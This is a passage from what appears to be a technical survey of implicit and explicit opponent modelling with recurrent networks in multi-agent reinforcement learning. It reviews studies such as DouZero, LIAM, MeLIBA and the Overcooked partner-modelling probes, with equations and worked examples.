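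The training target is the return from step $t$ to the end of the game, $y_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$. With $\gamma = 1$ and a reward of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, every move in a won game has a target of +1. The target includes no value estimate, so there is no bootstrapping. This avoids Q-learning's known tendency to overestimate values, which comes from taking the maximum of many noisy estimates. It also removes the need to evaluate every legal move in the next position to compute a target. The drawback is that the targets are noisy, because a good move in a lost game has a target of −1. Zha and colleagues compensate by generating many games in parallel.

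DouZero also avoids stored hidden states. Each training example contains the last fifteen moves, which the LSTM processes again with its current weights, so no saved vector can go out of date. The learner discards each example after sampling it, which matters because whole-game returns measure the policy that played the game, and that policy may no longer be the current one. The drawback of this design is that the LSTM receives nothing from before the last fifteen moves, though the state features separately list all the cards each other player has played.

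DouZero won 58.6% of its games against DeltaDou, the strongest earlier program, and ranked first among 344 programs on the online platform Botzone. Whole-game returns were probably not essential to these results, because a variant with bootstrapped targets learned only slightly more slowly in a single run.

These results are weak evidence for opponent modelling. DouZero trains by self-play, so it meets only versions of itself. The win rates also measure the whole system, including features unrelated to the LSTM. The LSTM may be useful mainly because past moves reveal which cards a player is likely to hold. A later version, DouZero+, added opponent modelling, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

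### What to feed the encoder

The encoder can extract only information that its inputs contain, so it helps to include the learner's last action, any visible actions of the other agents, and the last reward along with the current observation.

In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) tested a simulated walking robot that could not observe its own velocity. Adding past rewards to the encoder's input raised the robot's return from 982 to 1,345, probably because the reward partly reveals the velocity. *ODE-based Recurrent Model-free Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2023) also reports better results when the encoder receives the observation, the reward and the previous action together. Neither experiment involved other agents, but a reward can also reveal an unseen partner's choice, as it does in the coordination game.

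The way actions enter the recurrent update can also matter. Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, compare several options. The paper carries a note of review on OpenReview, a site for peer review, so the work is probably older than its 2026 posting. Let $x_t$ contain the current observation and the previous hidden state, and let $e(a_{t-1})$ be a vector with a 1 for the last action and 0 elsewhere. The additive and multiplicative updates are

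$$h_t = \sigma\big(W^x x_t + W^a e(a_{t-1}) + b\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_t = \sigma\big(W_{a_{t-1}}\, x_t\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. In the additive update, the last action shifts the input to $\sigma$ by a fixed amount. In the multiplicative update, each action has its own weight matrix, so the action can change the effect of everything else. This needs far more weights. For an Atari-sized network with 18 actions, Schlegel and colleagues count 38 million, compared with 2 million for the additive update.

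The networks had about the same number of weights, so the multiplicative ones had smaller hidden states. In one test, the agent moved around a ring of ten positions, only one of which had a distinctive observation, and had to predict when it would next see it. The multiplicative network learned this with backpropagation over only six steps and made the smallest errors. In a maze where the agent had to keep track of the direction it was facing, networks without action inputs failed, and additive ones did not learn within 300,000 steps. The action encoding made little difference in a simpler maze, where the agent only had to remember a signal from the start and its actions did not change what the signal meant. A GRU without any action input did best there.

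Games with other agents often resemble the harder maze. In the prisoner's dilemma example, a partner's cooperation reveals its type only if the learner has just defected. A multiplicative update can process the partner's move differently depending on the learner's last move. An additive update can also learn this distinction, for example with a unit that switches on only when the learner has defected and the partner has cooperated. Schlegel and colleagues did not test games with other agents, so the size of the multiplicative update's benefit in such games is unknown.

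### How the value error trains the encoder

The value error, an implicit model's only training signal, reaches the encoder through the hidden state. Let $Q_t$ be the value of the action that the learner took at step $t$, and let $\theta_e$ be the encoder's weights. Training treats the target $y_t$ as fixed, so the gradient of the squared error is

$$\frac{\partial (y_t - Q_t)^2}{\partial \theta_e} = -2\,(y_t - Q_t)\;\frac{\partial Q_t}{\partial h_t}\;\sum_{k \le t}\left(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{k+1}}{\partial h_k}\right)\frac{\partial^{+} h_k}{\partial \theta_e}$$

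The symbol $\partial^{+}$ marks the direct effect of the weights on the update at step $k$, with $h_{k-1}$ held fixed. The formula multiplies the error, the effect of the hidden state on the value, and the effect of each earlier update on the current hidden state. If one of these is close to zero, the encoder learns almost nothing from that step. In DRQN, $\partial Q_t/\partial h_t$ is the weight vector $w_a$ of the chosen action, so a component of $h_t$ with zero weight in $w_a$ receives no gradient from that action's error.

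In a mixture of experts, the signal to the gate has a particularly simple form. If $\ell_i$ is the gate's score for expert $i$ just before the softmax, then

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial \ell_i} = w_i\,(Q_i - Q)$$

When all the experts give the same value for an action, this is zero for every $i$, so the gate learns about the opponent only from actions whose values the experts disagree on.

The one-number encoder for the Left/Right game shows how weak the training signal can be. Suppose its step size is 1 instead of the correct 1.386. After two Lefts, the hidden state is 2 and the network estimates the value of Left as 0.728, but the true value is 0.765. The gradient of the expected squared error with respect to the step size is about −0.009. Because the gradient is negative, training increases the step size toward 1.386.

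However, the learner receives a reward of 1 or 0, never 0.765, so the error on any one example is either +0.27 or −0.73. The standard deviation of these errors is about 0.42, nearly twelve times their mean of 0.036, so the learner needs roughly 140 examples of this situation before the average error is as large as its standard error. Whole-game returns are usually noisier because they also include later rewards. Bootstrapped targets are less noisy, but early in training they come from a network that has not yet learned to distinguish the partners.

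### Sharing an encoder between actor and critic

In actor-critic methods, the critic's value estimates guide the training of the actor, the network that outputs the probability of each action. If both use the history as input, they can share one recurrent encoder or have separate ones.

A shared encoder saves computation, but it receives gradients from two losses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if the critic's loss dominates, the shared features may become good for predicting returns but poor for improving the policy. In off-policy experiments by Ni and colleagues on two simple tasks, agents with a shared encoder did not learn, while otherwise identical agents with separate encoders did. The actor's and critic's gradients differed greatly in scale, which suggests that the critic's overwhelmed the actor's. With separate encoders and careful tuning, their recurrent agents matched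 or beat more specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments.

Separate actor and critic encoders also learn different information. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on video games with many levels. Compared with a shared representation, the actor's own representation contained 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, and the critic's contained 35% more. If the same holds for partners, the critic's encoder would identify individual training partners more precisely than the actor's. This is untested, as their agents were not recurrent and learned only from fresh data.

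An actor and critics can share a sequence model without the failures that Ni and colleagues observed. In *AMAGO*, Grigsby, Fan and Zhu (2023) trained an actor and several critics off-policy on a single shared transformer and succeeded on long memory tasks. They combined the losses into one, kept the terms on a predictable scale, and prevented the actor's loss from changing the critics.

When the actor and critic have separate encoders, the value error no longer trains the actor's encoder. That encoder learns about the other agents only through the policy loss, which depends on the critic's estimates. Errors in those estimates can therefore lead the actor to ignore useful information.

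### Critics that receive the true state

Since the agent acts without the critic, designers who train in a simulator can give the critic information that the actor will never observe, such as the other agent's type. They often give the critic the true state instead of the history. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, show that this can bias the actor's updates, because the state does not show what the actor has observed.

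Suppose a learner plays one round of the coordination game with a partner that always plays A or always plays B, with equal probability. Before the round, it can give up 1 unit of reward to find out which. It earns 5 on average if it plays immediately and $10 - 1 = 9$ if it finds out first. Many actor-critic methods evaluate an action by the temporal-difference error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. Actions with positive errors become more likely.

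The true state here is the partner's type, which does not change when the learner looks, so a critic that receives only the state gives the same value before and after. If the learner rarely looks, this value is about 5, because nearly all of the critic's data come from uninformed play. With $\gamma = 1$, the error for looking is $-1 + 5 - 5 = -1$, and the average error for playing at once is 0, so training makes looking even rarer, although it is the better choice. A critic that also receives the history can learn that the position is worth 5 before looking and 10 afterwards. The error for looking is then $-1 + 10 - 5 = +4$.

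Baisero and Amato prove that when the policy depends on history, the value of a state is usually not well defined, because the same state can follow histories of any length and there is no fixed distribution over those histories. The target of a state-only critic can then keep shifting during training. They also prove that where the value is well defined, it is generally biased. Two histories can lead to the same belief about the state and still lead the policy to act differently. Their true values then differ, but a state-only critic gives both the same expected value.

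Their remedy is a critic $V(h,s)$ that receives both the history and the state. Its average over the states that are possible given the history is exactly the value the actor needs:

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\,[\,V(h,s)\,]$$

In principle $V(h)$ alone is enough, so the state adds no information that the policy update requires. Baisero and Amato suggest that the state helps because it is a ready-made feature, so the critic does not have to extract everything from the history.

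The three critics were tested on eight navigation tasks. In two of them, an agent had to visit a priest to learn whether heaven lay to the left or the right of a fork. Only the critic with both inputs led to a successful policy in those two tasks. The state-only critic was competitive in just one of the eight.

*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to teams of agents. It finds that the bias of state-only critics can be arbitrarily large, but that many popular benchmarks do not reveal it because too little is hidden from the agents. Adding the state to a history-based critic makes the policy updates noisier in theory, though Lyu and colleagues usually found it worthwhile. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) adds that a critic given both history and state may do best when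 designers select the relevant features by hand, since it then does not have to learn which information matters.

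## Does it help to train the network to predict the other agents as well?

A designer can train the network to predict the other agents' actions or observations, even if these are available only during training, by adding an extra objective called an auxiliary loss. This makes the opponent modelling explicit.

An experiment that tests whether predicting the other agents helps needs a baseline that is also recurrent, learns from the same data and has been tuned as much. Outperforming a memoryless network is not enough, because memory alone could explain the improvement.

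### Predicting actions alongside action values

Hong, Su and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Policy Inference Q-Network for Multi-Agent Systems*, added action prediction to a recurrent Q-network and called the result DRPIQN. Convolutional layers process each screen image, and LSTM layers carry information from one screen to the next. The network then computes two vectors. The vector $h^{Q}$ contains features for estimating action values, and $h^{PI}$ contains "policy features", from which a softmax layer predicts the other agent's action. To get the action values, the network multiplies the two vectors component by component and applies a final layer:

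$$Q = W\,(h^{Q} \odot h^{PI}) + b, \qquad \hat{\pi}^{o} = \mathrm{softmax}(V h^{PI} + c)$$

When a component of $h^{PI}$ is close to zero, it therefore suppresses the matching component of $h^{Q}$, so what the network has learned about the other agent can change which features of the situation it uses.

The training loss combines the usual Q-learning error $L^{Q}$ with a prediction loss $L^{PI}$:

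$$L = \lambda L^{Q} + L^{PI}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\sqrt{L^{PI}}}$$

$L^{PI}$ is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the action the other agent took. With five possible actions, an untrained network gives each a probability of about 0.2, so $L^{PI}$ is about 1.61 and $\lambda$ about 0.79. If $L^{PI}$ falls to 0.04, $\lambda$ rises to 5. Training thus concentrates on prediction first and on action values later. However, if the other agent acts at random, $L^{PI}$ stays near 1.61 and training never shifts towards action values.

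Hong and colleagues tested DRPIQN on a soccer game much like He and colleagues' game, with the same kind of attacking and defensive modes but with screen images as input. A win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. DPIQN is a version of DRPIQN without recurrence. Like the plain DQN, it receives the last twelve screens. DRQN is the plain recurrent Q-network. In the two-against-two results below, DPIQN and DRPIQN learned to predict both the teammate and the opponents.

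| Network | 1 vs 1, random mode | 1 vs 1, attacking | 1 vs 1, defensive | 2 vs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | −0.063 | −0.850 | 0.000 | −0.152 |
| DRQN | 0.028 | −0.025 | 0.168 | −0.031 |
| DPIQN | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.986 | 0.761 |
| DRPIQN | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.695 |

DRQN is the relevant comparison, and the gap is huge, but the baselines seem to have learned very little. A plain DQN trained only against the attacking mode scored 0.658 against that mode. The memoryless baseline of He and colleagues also scored well above zero in their version of the game, where it received ready-made features instead of images. All four networks used the same hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate), but the same settings can suit one network better than another.

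A further experiment makes it doubtful that prediction caused the whole gap. Hong and colleagues trained three variants of DPIQN, with and without the prediction loss and the adaptive weight. All three reached an average reward of about 0.8 in training, where some of the learner's moves are random. The full version reached it much faster, and its value loss fluctuated less. The prediction loss made learning faster, but DPIQN reached the same level without it, so DPIQN's advantage over DQN in final score may come mainly from the two multiplied vectors.

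In the two-against-two game, the best choice of prediction target depended on the network. DRPIQN scored 0.854 when it predicted only its teammate, 0.714 when it predicted only the opponents and 0.695 when it predicted both. DPIQN scored 0.761 when it predicted both and 0.233 when it predicted only its teammate.

Hong and colleagues also let the other players switch modes every four to ten steps, which those players had never done in training. Against a switching opponent in the one-against-one game, DRPIQN scored 0.947 and DPIQN 0.909. In the two-against-two game, DRPIQN kept 73% to 80% of its score when the opponents switched and 81% to 87% when the teammate did. Hong and colleagues did not run DRQN here, so we cannot tell whether prediction made the network more robust. Davies, Tian and Wang (2020), in *Learning to Model Opponent Learning (Student Abstract)*, point out that these opponents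 switched between fixed policies and did not learn. They also question whether predicting the next action is the best use of an opponent model, because other characteristics of the opponent may matter more.

### Reconstructing what the other agent sees

DRPIQN's value loss and prediction loss train the same layers. LIAM, short for Local Information Agent Modelling, separates them. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use an LSTM encoder that receives only the learner's own observations and past actions and outputs a vector $z_t$. A decoder then tries to reconstruct the other agent's current observation $\tilde{o}_t$ and action $u_t$ from that vector. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the loss is

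$$L = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\,\lVert f^{o}(z_t) - \tilde{o}_t \rVert^2 - \log f^{\pi}(u_t \mid z_t)\Big]$$

where $f^{o}$ and $f^{\pi}$ are the decoder's two outputs. The actor and critic receive $z_t$ along with the learner's current observation, but their losses do not change the encoder. Reward therefore has no direct influence on what the encoder stores. After training, the decoder is no longer necessary, so the agent can act without any data from the others.

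Double speaker-listener, one of the three test tasks, shows why this can work so well. Two agents must each walk to the landmark of their own colour. Each agent can see only the other's colour, but they can send each other messages. The partner's observation contains the learner's colour, so LIAM's training target includes the fact that the learner needs. After ten steps, the decoder identified the learner's colour more than 90% of the time. In one episode, its estimate favoured blue at step 7, and the learner walked towards the blue landmark. After the learner saw how its partner reacted to further messages, the estimate changed to red, which was correct.

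The other two tasks were level-based foraging, in which agents must sometimes cooperate to collect food, and a predator-prey game in which the learner is the prey. In each task, the learner encountered ten fixed policies. Papoudakis and colleagues compared LIAM with two reference points. NAM ("no agent model") is a recurrent policy trained only on reward, so it models other agents implicitly. FIAM ("full information") resembles LIAM, but its encoder receives the other agents' actual observations and actions during play as well as training. In all three tasks, LIAM's returns were closer to FIAM's than to NAM's.

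This is better evidence for prediction than a comparison with a memoryless network, but it leaves some doubt about the size of the benefit. Papoudakis and colleagues searched for hyperparameters in double speaker-listener, reused nearly all of them in the other tasks, and describe no separate search for NAM. Their actor and critic also share all hidden layers, so in NAM two losses train the recurrent network. Ni and colleagues found that a shared encoder could prevent learning altogether, although their agents trained off-policy, unlike those of Papoudakis and colleagues.

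What the decoder predicted also mattered. In double speaker-listener, returns fell when it reconstructed only the partner's observations or only its actions. They fell furthest when it predicted the learner's own next observation and action, so adding just any prediction task was not enough. Another baseline, CBAM, was trained to identify the partner's policy. It nearly matched LIAM in this task with ten partner policies but fell well behind with 100. In the other two tasks, it could not distinguish the policies.

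If the other agent's behaviour does not affect what the learner observes, LIAM's encoder gets no information about that agent and can only learn an average over the possible agents.

### Variational models and MeLIBA

Some of LIAM's ideas come from earlier work with variational autoencoders. A variational autoencoder encodes its input as a probability distribution over a short vector and decodes samples from that distribution. A penalty keeps the distribution close to a chosen prior. Papoudakis and Albrecht built two versions in *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020). OMDDPG encodes the opponent's observations and actions, and it needs this information during play as well as training. SMA2C encodes only the learner's own observations, actions and rewards, and the actor's and critic's losses also train its encoder.

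OMDDPG earned more reward than SMA2C against the five training opponents in all four main tasks, but it did poorly against unfamiliar opponents in two of them. These tasks had no implicit recurrent baseline, so the results do not measure the benefit of prediction. They do show that more information about an opponent's identity does not always bring more reward. With five opponents, a vector can hold at most $\ln 5$, or 1.61, nats of information about identity. In the predator-prey task, Papoudakis and Albrecht estimated 1.39 for SMA2C at the last step and 0.85 for OMDDPG, although OMDDPG earned more reward. The two methods use different reinforcement learning algorithms, which may explain part of the difference in reward.

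Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, did include an implicit recurrent baseline. Their method, MeLIBA, learns to predict the other agent's actions for the rest of the episode. It represents its belief about the other agent by the mean and variance of a distribution, with one part for that agent's lasting character and another for its changing mental state. The policy receives the mean and the variance, so it can take uncertainty into account. As in LIAM, the reward-based loss does not train the encoder.

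Zintgraf and colleagues compared MeLIBA with RL², a recurrent network that receives past states, actions and rewards and trains only on reward. Both methods found the optimal strategy in a repeated game of Chicken. The partner there swerves after the learner has swerved one, two or three times in a row, and the learner can soon tell which from its payoffs. In Treasure Hunt, two agents collect coloured coins and take them to matching banks. Some partners collect only one colour, so the learner should concentrate on the other colours. MeLIBA scored 10.1 and RL² 7.7, averaged over three training runs. The researchers suggest that RL² struggled because rewards in this game carry less information about the partner's strategy. However, they report testing a range of settings only for MeLIBA, so RL² may have been less well tuned.

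### Benefits and costs of prediction

The main argument for an auxiliary loss is that it provides a denser training signal, and the contrast between Chicken and Treasure Hunt fits this argument. If a partner makes ten moves and the learner receives a single reward at the end, the episode supplies ten labels for action prediction but only one reward. In the Left/Right game described earlier, prediction would add almost nothing, because the reward for playing Left is 1 exactly when the other agent plays Left.

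Prediction can also train the encoder to store evidence well before it affects reward, if the network is trained to predict far enough ahead. In the earlier example of a gesture that matters only in round ten, predicting all of the opponent's future actions, as MeLIBA does, would train the encoder to store the gesture from the start, while predicting only the next action would not.

A decoder also makes the model easier to inspect, as the colour estimates in LIAM show. If the decoder is accurate but the agent plays badly, the problem probably lies in how the policy uses the information.

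The extra computation can be modest. In tests with agents that exchange messages, *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that auxiliary prediction lengthened each training epoch by about 8% and improved performance by 16% on average. MeLIBA trained faster than RL² in Treasure Hunt, taking about 5 hours compared with 12, partly because it does not backpropagate the reward-based loss through the encoder.

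The most serious drawback is that the encoder may use its capacity on details that don't matter. Suppose a partner has two independent traits, each with two equally likely values. The first determines nine moves that the learner cannot see and that never affect its reward. The second determines a tenth hidden move, which does. If the encoder can keep only one bit, storing the first trait lowers the total prediction loss by $9 \ln 2 \approx 6.2$, and storing the second lowers it by $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training on prediction loss alone therefore favours storing the first trait, whereas a value loss would favour the second. The risk is greatest in methods like LIAM and MeLIBA, whose encoders get no training signal from reward.

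Prediction also requires data that may not be available, whereas the value loss needs only the learner's own experience. DRPIQN needs the other agent's actions as labels, and LIAM needs that agent's observations as well. A simulator can provide both, but a person playing against the agent does not normally supply a record of what they saw.

Two losses that train the same layers need a relative weight. DRPIQN computes this weight automatically. LIAM doesn't need one because each loss trains different layers, though each still has its own learning rate. In the double speaker-listener environment, most of the learning-rate combinations that Papoudakis and colleagues tried came close to the best result.

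### Comparisons with a strong recurrent baseline

Some recent work still compares prediction with a network that has no memory. Petran and Edelkamp's transformer predicts the opponent's destination from up to 50 past observations, while their baseline Q-network receives no past observations. On a map with seven pieces of food and a short radius of vision, the agent with the transformer, trained with three-step returns, collected 3.33 pieces on average, 0.64 more than the baseline. When they blanked the predictions after training, it collected 2.23, less than the baseline. So the agent relied on the predictions, although blanking them also gives the network an input it has never seen. Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge that their experiments do not separate the effect of predicting goals from the effect of having any structured summary of the history.

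*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark study for ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must cooperate with partners it has never met, provides the most careful comparison so far. It compares LIAM and MeLIBA with plain PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm. All three use the same recurrent architecture, training partners and number of training steps (30 million on most tasks and 60 million on the hardest). For each method and task, the study tried up to 140 hyperparameter configurations and chose the one that performed best with a separate set of partners. It then scored the agents with partners not used in training or tuning.

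Under these conditions, prediction had no consistent benefit:

- In level-based foraging, on a small and a larger grid, the three methods performed about equally.
- In Mini Hanabi, a small version of a cooperative card game, LIAM and MeLIBA did markedly worse than PPO.
- In two kitchens of the cooking game Overcooked, MeLIBA did substantially better than both PPO and LIAM. LIAM beat PPO in one of them.

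The foraging result differs from that of Papoudakis and colleagues, who found a clear advantage for LIAM in the same kind of game. Better tuning of the baseline may explain the difference, but the task may also contribute. Their grid was larger, at twenty by twenty, and the learner saw only four cells in each direction, so there was more hidden information to predict.

*JaxAHT* attributes the split between games to roles. In Overcooked, if one cook carries onions, the other should deliver dishes, so the best response changes sharply with the partner. Where a recurrent agent can already learn what it needs from reward, an auxiliary loss may add nothing and may conflict with what the agent learns from reward. As evidence for such learning, the study cites *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), which found that recurrent agents can model partners without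 an auxiliary loss. The explanation based on roles is still a hypothesis, since the study did not vary the roles while keeping the rest of a game fixed. The study's agents also learn only from fresh data, so the results may not carry over to a recurrent Q-network that trains from a replay buffer.

In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), an auxiliary loss for predicting other players also made agents perform worse in almost all cases. Predicting the agent's own map in addition to the other players' positions and inventories hurt performance significantly. Extra supervision had mixed results for DRON.

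*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* argues that no single prediction target suits every task. In rock-paper-scissors only the opponent's next move matters, whereas in chess the position several moves later may matter more. The paper's method, MIX, has four recurrent encoders, which learn to predict the opponents' actions, the opponents' observations, future states and the learner's future rewards, respectively. A gate trained together with the policy controls how much of each encoder's output is used. Each encoder has its own weights and its own loss, so the four losses don't need to be weighted against each other. Across several benchmarks, MIX matched or beat earlier opponent-modelling methods.

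The reward-predicting encoder is a partial return to implicit modelling. It learns to predict the sum of the learner's rewards over a fixed number of future steps, so training does not require the other agents' data and does little to make the encoder store details that never affect reward. In some environments, it produced more useful summaries than the encoders that predict states or actions.

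## What does the hidden state come to hold about the other agent?

To find out what a recurrent network trained only on reward stores in its hidden state, researchers compare that state with facts they know but the network cannot observe, such as how fast a partner works. The most direct such experiment is in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, for which Ruaridh Mon-Williams, Max Taylor-Davies and colleagues trained agents to play Overcooked.

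### An agent that assigns its partner's work

In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen and earn reward for each soup they deliver. Mon-Williams and colleagues divided the partner's work into two subtasks, putting ingredients in the pot and serving the soup. Each partner had a fixed policy and a separate cooldown for each subtask. The cooldown was the number of time steps the partner had to wait between actions. The learner could not observe the cooldowns, but an extra action let it choose its partner's subtask. To use this action well, the learner had to work out what each partner was good at.

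The learner was a GRU with a 128-component hidden state, trained with PPO on the reward for soups. Early in training it also received small, shrinking bonuses for intermediate steps such as putting onions in the pot. No part of the loss referred to the partner. Each cooldown was drawn from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 during training, and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 at test time. Because 2 and 3 appear in both sets, 4 of the 25 test combinations could also occur in training.

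Across five kitchen layouts, this agent earned more reward than a network without memory and more than the same GRU trained with a single partner. It was also better at giving partners the subtask they did faster. For each layout, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained five copies of each agent and kept the one with the highest return, so the results describe the best runs rather than typical ones.

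### Reading a partner's speed from the hidden state

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's internal vectors after the network has finished learning. To predict a partner's cooldown, the probe computes a score for each possible value $k$ and picks the highest:

$$\ell_k = w_k^{\top} h + c_k$$

Training the probe changes only $w_k$ and $c_k$, not the agent's weights. Each score is a weighted sum of the components of $h$, so the probe can do little computation of its own.

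Mon-Williams and colleagues recorded hidden states from episodes with 46 partners and trained separate probes for the two subtasks. They compared the agent trained with diverse partners, the agent trained with one partner, and a "non-influential" agent that met diverse partners but could not choose their subtask. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random vectors. Accuracy then rose for all three agents, and was highest for the agent with diverse partners and lowest for the non-influential agent.

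The single-partner agent's second place is surprising because its partner never varied during training, so it had no use for information about speed. But a partner's movements are visible in the observations, and a recurrent network that responds to them will carry traces of how often they occur. A probe can detect these traces even if the agent doesn't need them.

Averaging may also have raised the probes' accuracy, because each probe's input was the average of all hidden states up to a given step. Suppose one component is 1 when the partner moves and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.5 for a partner that moves every second step and 0.1 for one that moves every tenth, so a probe could read the speed from the average even if the network had no memory. This cannot by itself explain the differences between the three agents, since all the probes used averages, but it makes the absolute accuracies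 hard to interpret. The probes were also tested on the same partners they were trained on, with different starting positions, so high accuracy does not show that the hidden state represents unfamiliar speeds in the same way as familiar ones.

### Why influence over the partner matters

A small example shows why an agent that cannot assign subtasks might store less about its partner. Suppose each partner is fast at one subtask and slow at the other, with both kinds equally likely. The team delivers 10 soups if the partner does its fast subtask and 4 if it does its slow one. An agent that assigns subtasks without recognising its partner averages 7 soups, and one that recognises its partner quickly gets close to 10. Now suppose the partner always prepares ingredients. The agent should then serve whichever kind of partner it has, so recognising the partner doesn't help the team deliver more soups.

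In this second case, a loss that trains only the policy does not push the encoder to store the partner's speed, but a value loss still does, because speed affects the return. A value network that cannot distinguish the partners predicts 7 soups for both, with a squared error of 9, while one that can distinguish them can bring the error close to zero. If actor and critic share an encoder, the critic's loss may therefore preserve some information about speed that the actor doesn't need. By the same reasoning, a recurrent Q-network should store more about a partner it cannot influence than a separate actor's encoder would. Mon-Williams and colleagues did not test a Q-network, but Garcin and colleagues found a similar difference between critics and actors.

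Another observation supports the idea that the encoder stores what the task requires. The learner itself had a cooldown of 2. When Mon-Williams and colleagues made the learner faster, it learned a policy that did not depend on its partner's abilities, presumably because it could do most of the work alone.

Missing evidence may explain part of the non-influential agent's result, though. Its partner switched subtasks halfway through so that the agent could see the partner's speed on both. Before the switch, the agent had seen only one subtask, so no encoder could have stored the partner's speed on the other. An experiment that gave both agents the same schedule of partner behaviour, but let only one of them choose it, would distinguish the effect of missing evidence from that of not needing the information.

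### A change of partner at step 300

In a second experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced the partner at step 300 of each 600-step test episode with one that had the opposite strengths. They did not signal the change to the learner or reset its hidden state. In all three layouts tested, soup production recovered after the switch. On average, the partner spent most of its time on the first subtask before step 300 and on the second subtask afterwards. The learner's hidden states also moved towards those it had in ordinary episodes with the new kind of partner.

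To do this, an encoder has to give less weight to older evidence. The encoder for the Left/Right game described earlier cannot, because it weights every move equally. After 300 steps against type L, its count of Lefts minus Rights would be about 180. If type R then took over, the count would take roughly another 300 steps just to return to zero. The Overcooked agent's training favoured a more flexible update, because half of the episodes included a switch at a random time. An encoder trained only with partners that stay for the whole episode might adapt much more slowly.

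### Agents that cannot see their partner

In the third experiment, agents could not see their partners. These "blind" agents observed only their own position, orientation and the object they were holding. Their partners all worked on preparing ingredients and differed in how often they acted at random, from never to always. Blind recurrent agents trained with diverse partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for recurrent agents trained with a single partner and 1.08 for agents without memory.

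Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner models emerge even in blind agents, but the scores alone do not establish this. A blind agent needs memory even to keep track of the kitchen, such as what it last put in the pot, so much of the gap between 9.43 and 1.08 may have nothing to do with the partner. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 shows that diverse training helped, but a single cautious routine that works reasonably well with every partner could also produce that gap. The study reports how many soups these agents delivered but no probe results for them, so it is unclear whether their hidden states held information about the partner's competence.

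All agents in the study learned with PPO from fresh data, so the experiments do not test whether a recurrent encoder would learn the same thing from a replay buffer.

### Beliefs inside recurrent Q-networks

The closest evidence on Q-learning comes from tasks without other agents. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent Q-networks on problems whose rules they knew, so they could compute or approximate the correct belief at every step. They then estimated the mutual information between the hidden state $h$ and the belief $b$:

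$$I(h;b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(h,b)}{p(h)\,p(b)}\right]$$

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are independent. Unlike the accuracy of a linear probe, it also includes information that the hidden state encodes nonlinearly.

In the T-Maze task, an observation at the start shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a long corridor. The agent must walk to the end and turn the right way. This resembles meeting a partner whose early gesture reveals its type but matters only much later. With a corridor of length 50, there are 102 combinations of position and treasure side, so a perfect hidden state would carry $\log_2 102 = 6.67$ bits about the belief. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits. Mutual information and return rose together during training, with a correlation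 of 0.82, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum return.

However, the total can be high even if the network has not stored the fact that matters. Only 1 of the 6.67 bits concerns the side the treasure is on, and the other 5.67 concern the agent's position. A network that tracked its position perfectly but did not retain the treasure's side would pass the 5-bit mark and still have to guess at the junction. Similarly, a hidden state could contain detailed information about a partner's position but none about its type.

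In another task, the agent climbs a mountain using noisy altitude readings, without knowing which way it is facing. This hidden direction is closer to a partner's type, since it stays fixed for the whole episode. Returns again increased sharply as the mutual information rose from about 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

Lambrechts and colleagues also tested what happens to irrelevant information by giving the agent noisy observations of variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward. As training went on, the hidden state carried more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones, and this continued long after the agent had reached the best possible policy. But in the T-Maze with four irrelevant variables, the hidden state still contained more information about them than about the relevant ones, because the random drift generates so much information. Training on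 a value loss thus shifts the hidden state towards information that matters for reward, but the state can still hold a lot of irrelevant information.

These experiments measure correlations, so they do not prove that representing the belief better caused the higher returns. Networks that learn quickly may improve at both representing the belief and earning returns. The Q-networks processed each history from its first step, which avoids stale hidden states.

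### When a task rewards memory of other agents

Zhou, Asher and colleagues (2019), in *On Memory Mechanism in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask which multi-agent tasks require memory. They distinguish "internal" agents, which the designer controls when the system is in use, from "external" agents, which someone else supplies. If every agent is internal and can see the full state, the designer can in principle compute one joint policy in advance, so no agent needs memory. With external agents, memory can help even when the state is fully visible.

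Their simplest test is repeated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent whose probabilities for the three moves change at random from one episode to the next. A policy without memory earns 0 on average, whatever it plays. A policy that remembers can count the opponent's moves and play the one that beats the most frequent:

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + x_t$$

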